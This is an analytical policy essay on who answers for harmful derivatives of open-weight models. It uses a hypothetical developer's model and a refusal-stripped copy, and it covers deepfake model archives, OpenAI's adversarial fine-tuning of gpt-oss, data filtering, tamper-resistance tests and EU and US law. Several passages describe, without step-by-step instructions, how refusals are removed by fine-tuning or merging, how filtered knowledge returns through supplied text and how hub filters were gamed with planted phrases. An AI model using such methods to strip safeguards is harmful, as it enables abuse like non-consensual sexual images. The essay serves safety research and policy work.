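In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a 4chan board where people ask strangers to make sexual images of women they name or show in a photograph. They collected posts for 41 days in early 2026 and found links to 1,451 sexual models, almost all through one archive. About 63 per cent of the models shared through that archive had disappeared from their original hub at least once, but people could still download them.

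None of these figures gives the share of deleted models that survived, because Cui and colleagues counted only links that still worked, and Wang and colleagues started from the archive's own listings. The best available estimate is that at least 5,000 of roughly 50,000 deleted models, or about a tenth, were available on Hugging Face by July 2025. The true share could be much higher, since 404 Media checked only one hub.

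It is also hard to tell whether the ban reduced abuse. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined the period when Civitai changed its rules, Britain strengthened enforcement against online harms and a large deepfake site closed. Activity moved to other sites, and the study found no evidence that it slowed overall. But the study measured activity on websites and forums, so it can't show how many people gave up because the models were harder to find.

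Deleting models of particular people may also protect celebrities more than other people. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8 per cent of the sexual images and videos on the 4chan board showed people who weren't famous. Makers of these images increasingly use models that can depict anyone, so there is often no model of the victim to delete.

Northlake couldn't count on payment companies to help with Kestrel. They acted against Civitai because they didn't want to be associated with whole categories of content, and there is no sign that any model developer asked them to. They would also have no service to cut off at a hub that takes no card payments.

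### Hubs that store the archive's files

The archive site in the *Monet* study keeps the descriptions and links but depends on a more conventional company, Hugging Face, as its main store for the files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of these files to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to 424 accounts. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report problems, but about 62 per cent of the repositories had no model card, so people browsing the site had little to alert them.

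Hugging Face therefore has much more power over these copies than any original developer. It could break most of the archive's links to its files by acting against a few hundred accounts. The archivists would still have their own copies and could look for another host, but hosting very large files costs money, and a smaller site might be slower or less reliable.

### Companies that run models for others

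Many people use models through a website or app instead of downloading them. The website or app sends requests to an inference service, a company that runs models on its own machines. If Northlake persuades such a service to drop Kestrel, the service's customers lose access at once unless they can run the model themselves or find another service.

These services already offer many models that hubs restrict. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 such models across two services, all but two of them on one service. About 39 per cent matched models on the archive. The services don't publish usage figures, so some of the models may have no users.

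A developer's policy has affected at least one service. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, banned sexually explicit uses of its models from 31 July 2025. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* covers people who run the weights themselves as well as those who use another company's site. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the hub would stop offering Stability's core models in its own image generator and remove explicit images made with them or their derivatives. The change affected fewer than 6,000 images.

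Civitai complied with Stability's new policy before it took effect and without a lawsuit. Like the clinical software firm, it was a known company with a business to protect. It was already in trouble with payment companies, so the policy may not have been its only reason. People who had downloaded the models could still use them at home.

A hub's suppliers can also pressure it. A cloud company or inference supplier can put the hub's whole service at risk, which Northlake can't do. Civitai's generator once relied on OctoML, which ran the models on Amazon's cloud servers. 404 Media reported that OctoML executives knew some of the images might count as child sexual abuse material. Both companies then introduced new measures against abuse, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*.

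None of this affects someone who runs Kestrel on a laptop. About 41 per cent of the models in the 10a Labs data have between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits home computers. But even people who run models at home often get them through a company. Of 1,643 applications that use language models without safeguards, 43 per cent mention Ollama, a program with its own online library of models, and only 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. If Ollama removed a model from its library, new users of those applications would have to find the file and set it up themselves.

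### Warnings and refusing access

Northlake could publish a warning about Kestrel the same day, without anyone's permission. The warning would need to include the file's hash as well as its name, because the next uploader may rename it. This could help the hospital, which does not want a model with its safeguards removed and could check the hash before installing anything.

A warning also helps people who want such a model to find it. For this reason, Cui and colleagues did not name the archive they studied. Northlake could send the details privately to hubs, hosting services and known business users, and publish only what ordinary users need to recognise the file. The studies of harmful derivatives count models and downloads, so they offer no evidence on how many people a warning would deter.

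The developer can also refuse to help the modifier further. Stability AI's policy lets it suspend or end a violator's access. A refusal would worry the clinical software firm if it needed technical support or early access to Heron's successor. It would matter little to someone with an anonymous account, who already has the file and can open another account to get the next one. Withdrawing Heron itself wouldn't help either. Casper and colleagues note that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible, but Kestrel already contains all the weights it needs.

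### Removing the wrong model

Before asking for a removal, Northlake has to be right that the model descends from Heron and that it is harmful. Suppose 95 per cent of its ancestry matches are correct. When Wang and colleagues checked their classifier by hand, about 88 per cent of its harm labels were correct. If Northlake did equally well and the two kinds of error were independent, the share of its notices that were right on both counts would be

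0.95 × 0.88 ≈ 0.84

About 160 of 1,000 notices would be wrong. Some would name models unrelated to Heron, and others would name harmless derivatives. The labels in *Monet* came from descriptions alone, so Northlake could do better by testing what each model produces.

Removing a model can do harm even when it is correctly labelled. Wang and colleagues searched GitHub for projects that used the models they had identified and found 1,102. Only 15 were clearly for harmful services, while 48 were for research or benchmarks. Someone who studies how to detect abusive images may need the models that make them. Henderson and Lemley also warn that broad terms of use discourage good-faith research.

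Broad rules are easier to enforce but remove more legitimate work. Civitai's ban covered satire as well as sexual images, and two of the deleted models that 404 Media found on Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin. Banning whole accounts also removes legitimate work. One of the three largest repackagers in the 10a Labs data had published more than 26,000 models, of which 364 were copies of models without safeguards.

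People can also trigger removals on purpose. Four developers filled the descriptions of 12 image models with politically sensitive Chinese phrases that had nothing to do with the models. They hoped that if someone copied a model to a stricter hub, the hub's automatic filters would delete the copy. These developers made harmful models, but a competitor could use the same trick to get a legitimate model removed.

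A hub can limit the damage by telling the uploader what the complaint is, keeping the file during the investigation and restoring it after a successful appeal. Whether it should block downloads while it investigates depends on who would be harmed by waiting. If a model makes sexual images of a real woman, people can make more of them each day it stays online, so the hub should block it before hearing an appeal. If the complaint is only that the clinical firm's model has weaker refusals than Heron, the hub could leave it up for a few days while someone tests it, because clinics may depend on it.

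## Testing and protecting a model before release

Until Northlake publishes Heron, it holds every copy and can retrain the model, delay the release or cancel it without asking anyone. After that, every remedy for a derivative like Kestrel depends on someone else.

Northlake can foresee the main kinds of changes people will make to Heron, though not who will make them, because people have made similar changes to earlier models. These include specialist fine-tunes like the clinical firm's, versions trained to stop refusing requests, compressed copies and merges. Northlake can make some of these itself, including a version like Kestrel, and test them while it can still change Heron.

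Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often the released version refuses unsafe requests. A high refusal rate for Heron would reveal little about Kestrel. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, writes that developers have historically ignored malicious fine-tuning.

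### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous derivatives they could of gpt-oss-120b before the company released it. They trained one version to stop refusing requests and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed the adversary would be an expert group that had at least a million dollars' worth of computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI kept the modified versions private.

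OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. One was whether an adversary could bring the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The other was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. If A is the score of the worst derivative, T the score that counts as High and B the score of the best existing open model, the two tests are

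A < T (absolute risk) and A − B is small (marginal risk)

In biology, the extra training cut refusals almost to zero without harming the model's general abilities. The comparison model was o3, which OpenAI ran on its own servers and had judged to be below High. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

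The cybersecurity training barely helped, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals did not improve its results. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and stopping too early.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach the High capability level in either field. Another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights in August 2025.

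Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open models the same extra training, so their comparison understates what those models could do, and gpt-oss probably added less risk than it suggests. But they also describe their training data as small and their tools as simple, so a real adversary might have made gpt-oss more capable than they did.

The marginal test can also fail when many developers use it. Suppose High is 20 points above the best open model, and each developer accepts a release that adds up to 3 points. After seven such releases, the best open model could be 21 points better and over the threshold, although every developer passed its own marginal test. The auditors of the three smelters had a similar problem, because each checked one purchase and nobody checked the total. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

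### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method, including METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR counted eight as implemented and one important one as partly addressed. The review improved the tests. For example, OpenAI fixed a version of the laboratory protocol test that had been overestimating performance, and reran all the models.

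OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High. The criteria matter because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except the protocol test. The finding that o3 was below High may therefore have depended heavily on that test. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't share them, so outsiders who read the scores can't tell which ones would have stopped the release.

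OpenAI also kept the review narrow. Reviewers could only propose work taking at most 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. Auditors of conflict minerals reports had a similarly limited job.

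A biology start-up with more money than the adversary OpenAI imagined could retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and publish the result, and someone else could then misuse that model. METR notes that the study did not cover this scenario. This omission matters particularly for derivatives because several people often contribute to a harmful derivative, as they did to Kestrel, and the person who pays for the expensive step may mean no harm.

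I still think the study was much more useful than a refusal test, because it examined models that strangers might make. Its main weakness is that OpenAI didn't publish the threshold, which it could do without any new experiments.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Training a model to refuse usually leaves its underlying knowledge in place, so later training can easily bring harmful answers back. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

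*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested data filtering on several models with 6.9 billion weights, which were each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed about 8 per cent of the main training text. In the last phase of training, a milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

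O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models, which resisted up to 10,000 training steps (updates of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Defences added after the original training failed more than ten times sooner. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filter also remained effective when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless text, although such fine-tuning quickly undid one of the leading defences added after training. This is good news for a developer like Northlake, because the clinical firm couldn't accidentally restore the missing knowledge by training Heron on ordinary notes.

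The longest attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour. OpenAI's imagined adversary could spend 10,000 times as much. The experiment is therefore good evidence that filtering stops cheap tampering, but not that it would stop a well-funded group. Casper and colleagues add that it is unclear how much of an obstacle obtaining the training data would be.

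The tests also measured answers to questions about biology, not the ability to carry out an attack. The filtered models did as well as before on school and college biology, but that comparison left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with the dangerous material. A hospital might need that knowledge, so Northlake should test a filtered Heron on both subjects before promising clinics that it has lost nothing.

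### When a filter fails

A model doesn't need to remember what it can look up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding one of the later defences made the models worse at using the passage, but nothing they tried withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. They point out that a person with the same search tool could find the passage without a model, so the model might add little. That depends on whether a model that doesn't know a subject searches as badly as a human novice, which Casper and colleagues say nobody had tested directly in large models.

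OpenAI's filtering seems to have achieved much less. It cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that cut. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. Still, halving a dataset may leave most of its facts in the remaining half, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the whole topic. Casper and colleagues also conclude that success may depend on the details of the filter.

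Success also depends on the type of harm. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out an entire scientific field can produce a lasting safeguard, while filtering out toxic language doesn't. Cybersecurity may be especially difficult because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

More recent work is encouraging but has the same gap. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents became more effective as models grew. The researchers call for tests beyond 7 billion weights and warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from material it finds with a search tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, also lists outside tools as a limit on what filtering can guarantee. Heron, with 8 billion weights, is close to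 the sizes that researchers have tested, but Kimi K2.5 is well over 100 times larger.

Northlake also has to filter before it has a finished model to test. If a test just before release shows that the filter failed, Northlake may have to repeat months of training. Trying the filter on a smaller model first would reduce that risk, although the smaller model might not learn from scraps of text as well as Heron would.

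### Training a model to resist tampering

Northlake could instead train Heron to keep its refusals when someone modifies it. This is cheaper because Northlake can start from a finished model, but the results have been poor. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that such defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers have attacked the defences, even the best have lasted only several hundred training steps.

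Hossain, Kowal and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests in *TamperBench* (2026). They tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They scored how fully each model complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. They counted only models that kept at least 90 per cent of their original score on a general knowledge test, to exclude those that tampering had broken.

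All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 to which other researchers had added defences. The sweep covered models with up to 8 billion weights, so it is directly relevant to Heron. But it tested whether models keep refusing, so it isn't evidence against leaving knowledge out of the training data.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* identifies two techniques as the most important: filtering the training data, and an audit in which outsiders can modify the model as well as question it. Institute staff helped write *Deep Ignorance*, so the institute's endorsement of filtering isn't independent, but the *TamperBench* results do support ranking filtering above training a model to resist tampering. The institute also says no current solution offers a hard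 guarantee.

### Releasing in stages

A developer that is unsure about a model can release it gradually. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) recounts that in 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. OpenAI published the full version later that year.

Northlake could move Heron through four stages, and could stop at any of them.

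| Stage | What Northlake can still do | What it or its users give up |
|---|---|---|
| People use Heron on Northlake's servers | Watch for misuse, block users, withdraw the model | Clinics must send their notes to Northlake, and researchers can't examine the weights |
| People also fine-tune Heron on those servers | See the derivatives and delete them | Modifiers can make only the changes the service allows |
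| Approved people receive the weights | Know who has copies and hold them to a contract | Hobbyists may not qualify, and any recipient could leak the file |
| Anyone can download the weights | Stop offering the file and publish a safer successor | Control over every existing copy |

The second stage is unusually valuable for due diligence, because Northlake could see every derivative as people made it. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer at this stage would typically not want to restrict fine-tuning data, since it wants to observe realistic misuse before the full release. But someone who plans to misuse Heron, and expects the weights to become public, has a good reason to wait. A trial without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the full release will be safe.

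Developers can also use technical measures to restrict a model they share. They can keep some layers on their own servers, but sending data back and forth slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. They can lock the model to approved hardware, but many users don't own it. Encryption can let people run a model without seeing its weights, but it currently works only for models with tens of millions of weights, and Heron has 8 billion.

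Staged release gives the developer time to find problems, but the developer gives up its control when it publishes the weights. If it never publishes them, nobody outside can build on the model freely, and legitimate users lose out as they do when a model is withdrawn.

Meta's Muse Spark may be a commercial example of staged release. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) described it as mainly an in-house tool, although Meta had released its earlier models with open weights. By December, a comparison that Amazon published included an open-weight model called Muse Spark Open. However, Meta may have had business reasons for this order, and a delay protects people only if the developer uses it to look for harm.

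### Why a test goes out of date

A release test estimates the worst derivative people could make with the tools, data and models available that month. People get better at using Heron's weights after release, even though the weights stay the same.

A filtered Heron might know little about a dangerous subject, but a better search tool could supply what it lacks. Training data can also improve. In 2025, OpenAI used o3 to write some of the training examples for its biology test, and by December 2026 anyone could download a much stronger assistant. In the comparison Amazon published (2026), the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro beats GPT-5.5, a far newer OpenAI model than o3, on every benchmark.

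Merges are even harder to cover. Northlake can merge Heron with fine-tunes that it makes itself, but not with those that strangers will publish next year. If Heron had 300 fine-tunes, there would be

300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850

possible pairs to merge, before anyone varied the proportions. Northlake would have to test a sample, starting with the pairs most likely to combine a dangerous skill with weak refusals. Casper and colleagues note that researchers haven't yet tested merging as an attack on models trained to resist tampering.

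The marginal risk from a released model can fall over time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached a score to the release of an open model that matched it. The gap was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out on 4 November, and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo on 1 December. Using a different measure, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag at about 4.4 months. With open models improving this fast, an older one soon stops being the best starting point for a harmful derivative.

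The worst derivative of gpt-oss is probably more capable today than it was in August 2025, but someone who wanted to do harm would now have better models to choose from. Developers should first retest the strongest open models, then those that remain popular because they run on ordinary computers, as Heron does. Northlake can use a retest to decide which derivatives to look for, when to warn users and what to change in Heron's successor.

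### What developers published in 2026

Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports and model cards of ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025. For six families, the developers mentioned choosing training data for safety, in some cases in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing tampered versions. No developer mentioned training models to resist tampering or releasing them in stages. Developers may do more than they report, so these figures measure only disclosure.

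A second developer, Thinking Machines, has since published such a test. It released a model called Inkling on 15 July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the licence as Apache 2.0 and lists fine-tuning among the intended uses. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's own safety evaluations, tests by four independent organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. NVIDIA also lists tests on variants of Inkling with their refusals suppressed.

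Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This conclusion again uses the marginal test, which has the same weakness when one developer after another relies on it.

The leading open-weight models are now newer than Inkling. On 3 December, Raschka ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first overall and Ergo first among American models. When Amazon introduced Ergo, it gave benchmarks for coding, science and office work, described the model's speed and cost, and told customers they could customise it with their own data. Developers don't normally report safety tests in detail in launch announcements, so it is unclear whether Amazon tested fine-tuned versions. It is also unclear whether Moonshot tested fine-tuned versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Thinking Machines has a newer open-weight model too, Inkling 2 Small, and would need to repeat the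 fine-tuning study on that model to know what strangers could make from it.

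## Who answers for a derivative: the law and the arguments

OpenAI and Thinking Machines chose to test fine-tuned versions of their models before release. Neither the European Union nor California requires such tests for a model as small as Heron. Once someone else has changed the model, the law is often unclear about who is responsible for the result. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, comes closest to setting a rule.

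### What the AI Act asks of Northlake

The Act sets separate duties for models and for the systems that companies build with them. A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), if Northlake uploads Heron to Hugging Face, the provider is Northlake, not Hugging Face. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

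Much depends on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. A common estimate for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

If Northlake trained Heron's 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, the training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³, so Heron qualifies. The Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ has "systemic risk", meaning that it could do damage on the scale of the whole EU market. Heron's training took about one-fourteenth of that.

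Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. An open-source provider only has to adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, unless its model has systemic risk.

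To get this exemption, Northlake has to let anyone use, change and share Heron without payment, and publish the weights along with information on the model's design and use. A licence that bans commercial use or requires very large users to get a separate licence doesn't qualify, but proportionate safety restrictions are acceptable. If Heron meets these conditions, neither of Northlake's remaining duties requires it to find out what other people have made from Heron.

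Whatever the licence, providers of models with systemic risk must also test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

### The one-third line

In the Commission's view, a modifier becomes the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is whether the modifier used more than a third of the original training compute. For Heron the line is

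7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 = 2.4 × 10²³

Fine-tuning all of Heron's weights on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 1/50,000 of the threshold. The clinical software firm would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it. The person who merged two fine-tunes used about three operations per weight, or 24 billion in total, and did no training.

Cursor probably exceeded the threshold with Composer 2. If its vice-president's figure is right, the further training took three times as much computing as training Kimi K2.5 did, or nine times the threshold.

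A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. The technical documents go to regulators and to companies that build on the model, so Cursor's ordinary customers might still not have learned about Kimi from them. They might have learned about it from the public training summary, because the Commission's template calls for information about modified models, according to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) by the law firm Orrick.

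If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, it must use a third of 10²³ as the threshold for a model without systemic risk. For Heron this would be about a seventh of the true threshold, so Northlake could expose modifiers to extra duties by not publishing its training figures. Orrick points out that the guidelines don't specify whether several small modifications by one company are counted together. It is also unclear which model counts as the original in a long chain of fine-tunes by different people.

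Merges raise a similar problem. To decide whether a merged model has systemic risk, the Commission counts the compute used to produce all the weights that went into it. If that meant counting Heron's compute again for every parent model, anyone could pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations in a few minutes by merging 14 fine-tunes of Heron. It would make more sense to count a shared ancestor once.

The one-third rule appears to be unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the EU's main amendments to the AI Act in July 2026, and none of them affects the rule. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 2026, but the Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025.

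Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to recall a model, but a recall would not affect copies on private disks. On 24 August the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

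### Cheap changes with large effects

Training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. Someone can remove a model's refusals with very little training, and Kestrel's maker did so with none. The guidelines partly allow for this, because the one-third line is only an indicator and a change that uses little compute could still be significant. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically when" they exceed one third. A hobbyist reading that would reasonably conclude that the duties don't apply.

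Researchers have proposed judging a modified model by what it does. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, bases the decision about whether a model is new on changes in its behaviour. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would combine a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the change introduces or increases a risk. Under either approach, a regulator could treat the no-refusal version of Heron as a new model. Somebody would have to test it first, though, whereas a modifier can calculate compute in advance.

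Below the threshold, neither the Act nor the guidelines make anyone clearly responsible for the changes. Orrick infers from this that the original provider stays responsible, even for changes it didn't make. The Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the provider anything, so Orrick advises providers to demand reports and audit rights by contract. That could work for a commercial licence, but the provider of an open-weight model might lose its open-source exemption by adding such terms. Northlake also doesn't know who most of the modifiers are.

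Orrick sees a possible exception for a company that releases a modified model under its own name. On that reading, the anonymous account may have become Kestrel's provider by renaming the model, although it changed none of the weights and nobody knows who runs the account.

For models with systemic risk, the Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above the one-third threshold will change the risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee at least some smaller modifications, including the removal of refusals.

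A developer can also avoid becoming the provider by clearly excluding the EU from its licence. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the provider. Developers, like buyers of minerals from Congo, can find it easier to withdraw than to comply. Smaller European companies would then have to take over the compliance work or use another model.

### When someone builds a product

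A company can also take on duties by changing what an AI system is for. The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and some medical devices. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose system to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it hasn't changed the model's weights.

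One of CERRE's harder cases is a company that gives all its staff a general assistant, which someone in the personnel department then uses to summarise and compare CVs. It isn't clear whether the company has turned the assistant into a high-risk system. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers.

The clinical software firm faces a similar boundary. A tool that only writes up what a doctor said is less likely to be high-risk than one that suggests a diagnosis. If the firm's tool is high-risk, the firm must manage risks and document the system, and it may need information about Heron that only Northlake has. The open-source exemption means Northlake does not have to prepare that information.

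The July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products. They also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown, the ban covers systems made for that purpose, systems sold without reasonable safeguards against it, and companies that use them to make such images. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

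The ban applies to systems, and under the Act a model normally needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system. The ban clearly covers an app that undresses people in photographs. Someone who uploads only model weights that do the same thing could argue that they aren't a system yet. Most of the models that researchers counted on Civitai and its archives are weights of this kind, and regulators or courts will have to settle whether the ban covers them.

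### Compensation after harm

The AI Act regulates companies but doesn't compensate people who get hurt. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation for damage caused by defective products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

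The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This should protect most hobbyists. It may protect Northlake too, but a company that gives Heron away to sell support or collect users' data would have trouble calling that non-commercial. If the clinical firm puts a free model into a paid product, the firm answers for defects in the model as well as in its own work.

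Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg want this rule to match the AI Act, so that a model's new provider is also its new manufacturer. But if regulators kept the one-third threshold for both, someone hurt by a model fine-tuned with little compute could lose the right to claim from the modifier. Matching the two rules therefore depends on adopting Hacker and Holweg's broader test of risk.

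Where no product safety rule sets a threshold, the directive treats a change as substantial if it increases the risk and alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee. Read literally, this gives Northlake a reason not to investigate possible changes too thoroughly. If it tests Heron with its refusals removed and records the result, it has foreseen that change. A court might then find that someone who removes the refusals hasn't made a new product, leaving Northlake as the only manufacturer. CERRE points out a related incentive under the AI Act, where a provider's first assessment helps determine which later changes count as substantial.

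Hacker and Holweg suggest separating the two parties' contributions by having the developer keep a copy of the base model and run the harmful request on it. If the base model behaves well, the fault probably lies with the modification. This test would work for a fine-tune that learned false accusations from bad data. It works badly for Kestrel. Heron would refuse the request and pass the test, even though Kestrel's dangerous answer uses knowledge that Northlake trained into Heron.

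The EU's general due diligence law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adds little. It requires very large companies to look for human rights and environmental harms in their supply chains and, like the minerals rules, mostly concerns suppliers. After a revision that the EU agreed in December 2025 and adopted in early 2026, it covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover, starting in July 2029. Downstream, it covers only business partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company. A hub that hosts a model for a very large developer might count as a distributor, if a model is a product in this sense. The directive does not cover what customers or strangers do with the product.

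### American bills and an old meat grinder

California came close to making developers answer for derivatives with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. They would also have had to ensure, as far as they reasonably could, that a derivative's actions could be attributed to that derivative, which is close to a duty to trace.

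Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and spent more than $10 million doing so, would have become the developer of a new model. For a model at the 10²⁶ threshold, this is 30 per cent of the original compute, almost the same as the Commission's threshold of one third. The important difference is that below these thresholds the bill would have kept the original developer responsible, while the Commission's guidelines don't assign responsibility clearly.

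The bill's shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, so developers could still meet it after publishing a model's weights. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it didn't account for whether a model was used in risky settings. Heron would have needed about 139 times as much training to fall under the bill.

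SB 53, which California passed instead in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but doesn't make them responsible for strangers' derivatives. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that also covered some models distilled from the largest ones. That provision would have mattered for a much bigger version of Wren. The governor signed the bill that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

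Another Californian law, AB 316, stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the clinical firm nor Northlake could use that defence, but the injured person would still have to prove the rest of the case.

A claim against the developer usually requires proving negligence, which is mostly a matter of state law. The claimant has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. Another person's crime doesn't automatically excuse the developer, because the likelihood of that crime may be the reason the developer should have been careful.

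A well-known test from a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent:

failure to take the precaution is negligent if B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. In practice P should be the amount by which the precaution reduces that probability. Heron's training would cost about $1.5 million, assuming each processor costs $3 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Filtering the training data as O'Brien and colleagues did would add less than 1 per cent to that, or under $15,000. Filtering would be worth that cost if it made a $100 million disaster less likely by 0.015 percentage points. Staff time and any useful knowledge the filter removed would raise B.

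Courts have decided cases like Kestrel's involving physical machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine and a worker was injured. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the machine's design, because the machine was safe when sold. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), someone had removed the guard from a meat grinder and a 17-year-old employee lost his hand. Hobart, the manufacturer, knew that many customers removed the guard. The same court held that a manufacturer could still have a duty to warn people about using a machine without its guard.

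Northlake might therefore escape liability for Heron's design and still have to warn people about versions without refusals. A warning would help the hospital, which could read it, but not a woman whose picture someone puts into an image model, since she never sees the model.

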